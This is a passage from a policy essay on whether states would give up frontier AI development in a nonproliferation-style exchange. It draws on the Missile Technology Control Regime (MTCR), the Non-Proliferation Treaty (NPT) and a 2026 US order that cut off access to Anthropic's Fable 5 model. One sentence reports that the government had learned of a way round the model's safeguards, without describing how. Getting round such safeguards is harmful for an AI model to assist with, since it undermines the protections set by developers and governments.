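Talks between the United States and China have so far not produced a limit on the pace of AI development. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a meeting in China in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither side put the agreement in a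 written statement, VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Trump also declared that the United States opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence. A pause has some support in Congress, where Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called in November for urgent action to pause advanced AI development. But the American government can hardly negotiate a mutual halt while it rejects limits on its own laboratories.

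The Condor II is a much better comparison for states without a leading laboratory. These states would be giving up a costly project that had not yet earned anything, and they could still build businesses on other people's models. Cloutier and colleagues judge that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue. They also describe the fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leading laboratories' profit margins. If that happens, a late entrant would give up even less by staying out.

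The AI Frontiers commentary rejects the nuclear model for AI, but one of its points supports an exchange with these states. A country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even an old weapon transforms its position. AI is useful in proportion to how good it is, so a state that runs slightly older models keeps most of the value. The commentary allows one exception, since superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead. A government that believed this, and also believed it could win, would not give up its place in the race in return for cheap chips and medical software.

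A state between these groups, with a laboratory perhaps six months behind the leaders, has the hardest decision. It would need to know how much more customers pay for a model that is a few months newer. If most of them moved to cheaper, slightly older models, the laboratory's future income would be small and a modest offer might be enough. If they kept paying much more for the newest model, the laboratory would have to catch up to earn much, and its government could work out what that would cost. The financial accounts of second-rank laboratories would be better evidence than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's success is a poor guide to what the tenth entrant can expect.

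### Access that a supplier can withdraw

At 5:21 pm in Washington on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that the government had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

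The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

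A state that had closed its own laboratory would have much to worry about in this order. The order treated Britain like any other foreign country, and the government did not publish it or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies a 2018 law as the most likely basis. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

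The order set off a rush for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). This is the opposite of the reaction an exchange needs. Public figures in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to frontier models "critical infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists politicians calling for sovereignty who range from Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party in France, to Geert Wilders of the Netherlands. More than 170 technology executives protested in an open letter, the German broadcaster DW reported. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, compared the embargo with how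 the US handled the Snowden leaks, because both branded allies as adversaries.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, disagreed. In *The Anthropic episode*, he argues that the order was probably a response to a security problem and that Europeans should not read it as a deliberate "kill switch" against them. Others suspected the administration of punishing Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Under either explanation, the order was not aimed at foreign customers.

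This should not reassure a state that depends on American models. The United States threatened Argentina over its own missile, so Menem could remove the threat by changing his policy. The customers who lost Fable 5 had not caused the order and could not end it. A state could keep every promise in an exchange and still lose access because someone elsewhere found a flaw in a model's safeguards.

The harm was limited, however, because Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout. A hospital could probably have switched to a slightly weaker one the same day. A 19-day interruption is bad for a business that depends on the newest model, but most civilian users could cope with it.

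American policy has not become much more predictable since then. At the government's request, OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that the administration still had not published its framework for frontier models, and that outsiders could not tell whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

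The supply of chips can change just as suddenly. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because US officials thought the chips might end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive the chips in those countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. CNAS had named Brazil as a possible AI partner a year earlier, and Brazil had belonged to the MTCR for 31 years.

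A state could protect itself against losing access by insisting on a copy of a model that runs on its own chips. But that would weaken the supplier's best means of enforcing the exchange, which is its power to withdraw access. A reasonable compromise would be for the supplier to hand over the weights of a model several months old and sell the newest one through an API. The supplier would give away little that the state could not already download, and hospitals and tax offices would keep working through a dispute. Open-weight models therefore make a state's renunciation less reassuring to others but safer for the state itself.

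Only another emergency would really show whether promised access is reliable. If the United States restricted a model again but exempted countries it had promised access in writing, other governments would have good reason to accept such a promise. The United States might publish its framework sooner, but that would be weaker evidence.

### What the founding members keep

The MTCR's founders kept their missiles while asking Argentina to hand over its own. Under the NPT+ proposal, a few powers would likewise keep advanced AI. Hatz cites Boudreaux's argument that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

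The complaint is stronger for AI than for missiles. Giving up the Condor II did not make Argentina's farms or banks less productive. AI is useful across the economy, so a country whose models were always several months old could fall slightly behind in many industries at once. The founders would also be selling access to the countries that had stopped competing with them, and could raise the price.

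By Escudé's reasoning, a country that can't afford a frontier laboratory should still sign, since it might get cheaper chips by doing so. The reasoning is less convincing for a country that could afford such a laboratory.

A fairer bargain would limit the founders too. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons and committed them to pursue disarmament, but it set no deadline, and other members have complained about the slow progress ever since. Hatz reports Boudreaux's view that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He doubts that the major powers will find a similar basis for an AI agreement until they agree on what stability means.

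States could start with a smaller step, such as a cap on the size of the founders' own training runs, checked by the same inspectors who visit everyone else. They could also renounce frontier training for a fixed term. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and when its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, the non-nuclear states lost much of their leverage. A five-year term would suit AI better, because a state's chips would need replacing at about the time it had to decide whether the founders had kept their promises. A shorter term would reassure the state's neighbours for less time, but AI is changing so fast that a 25-year promise would probably not be worth much more.
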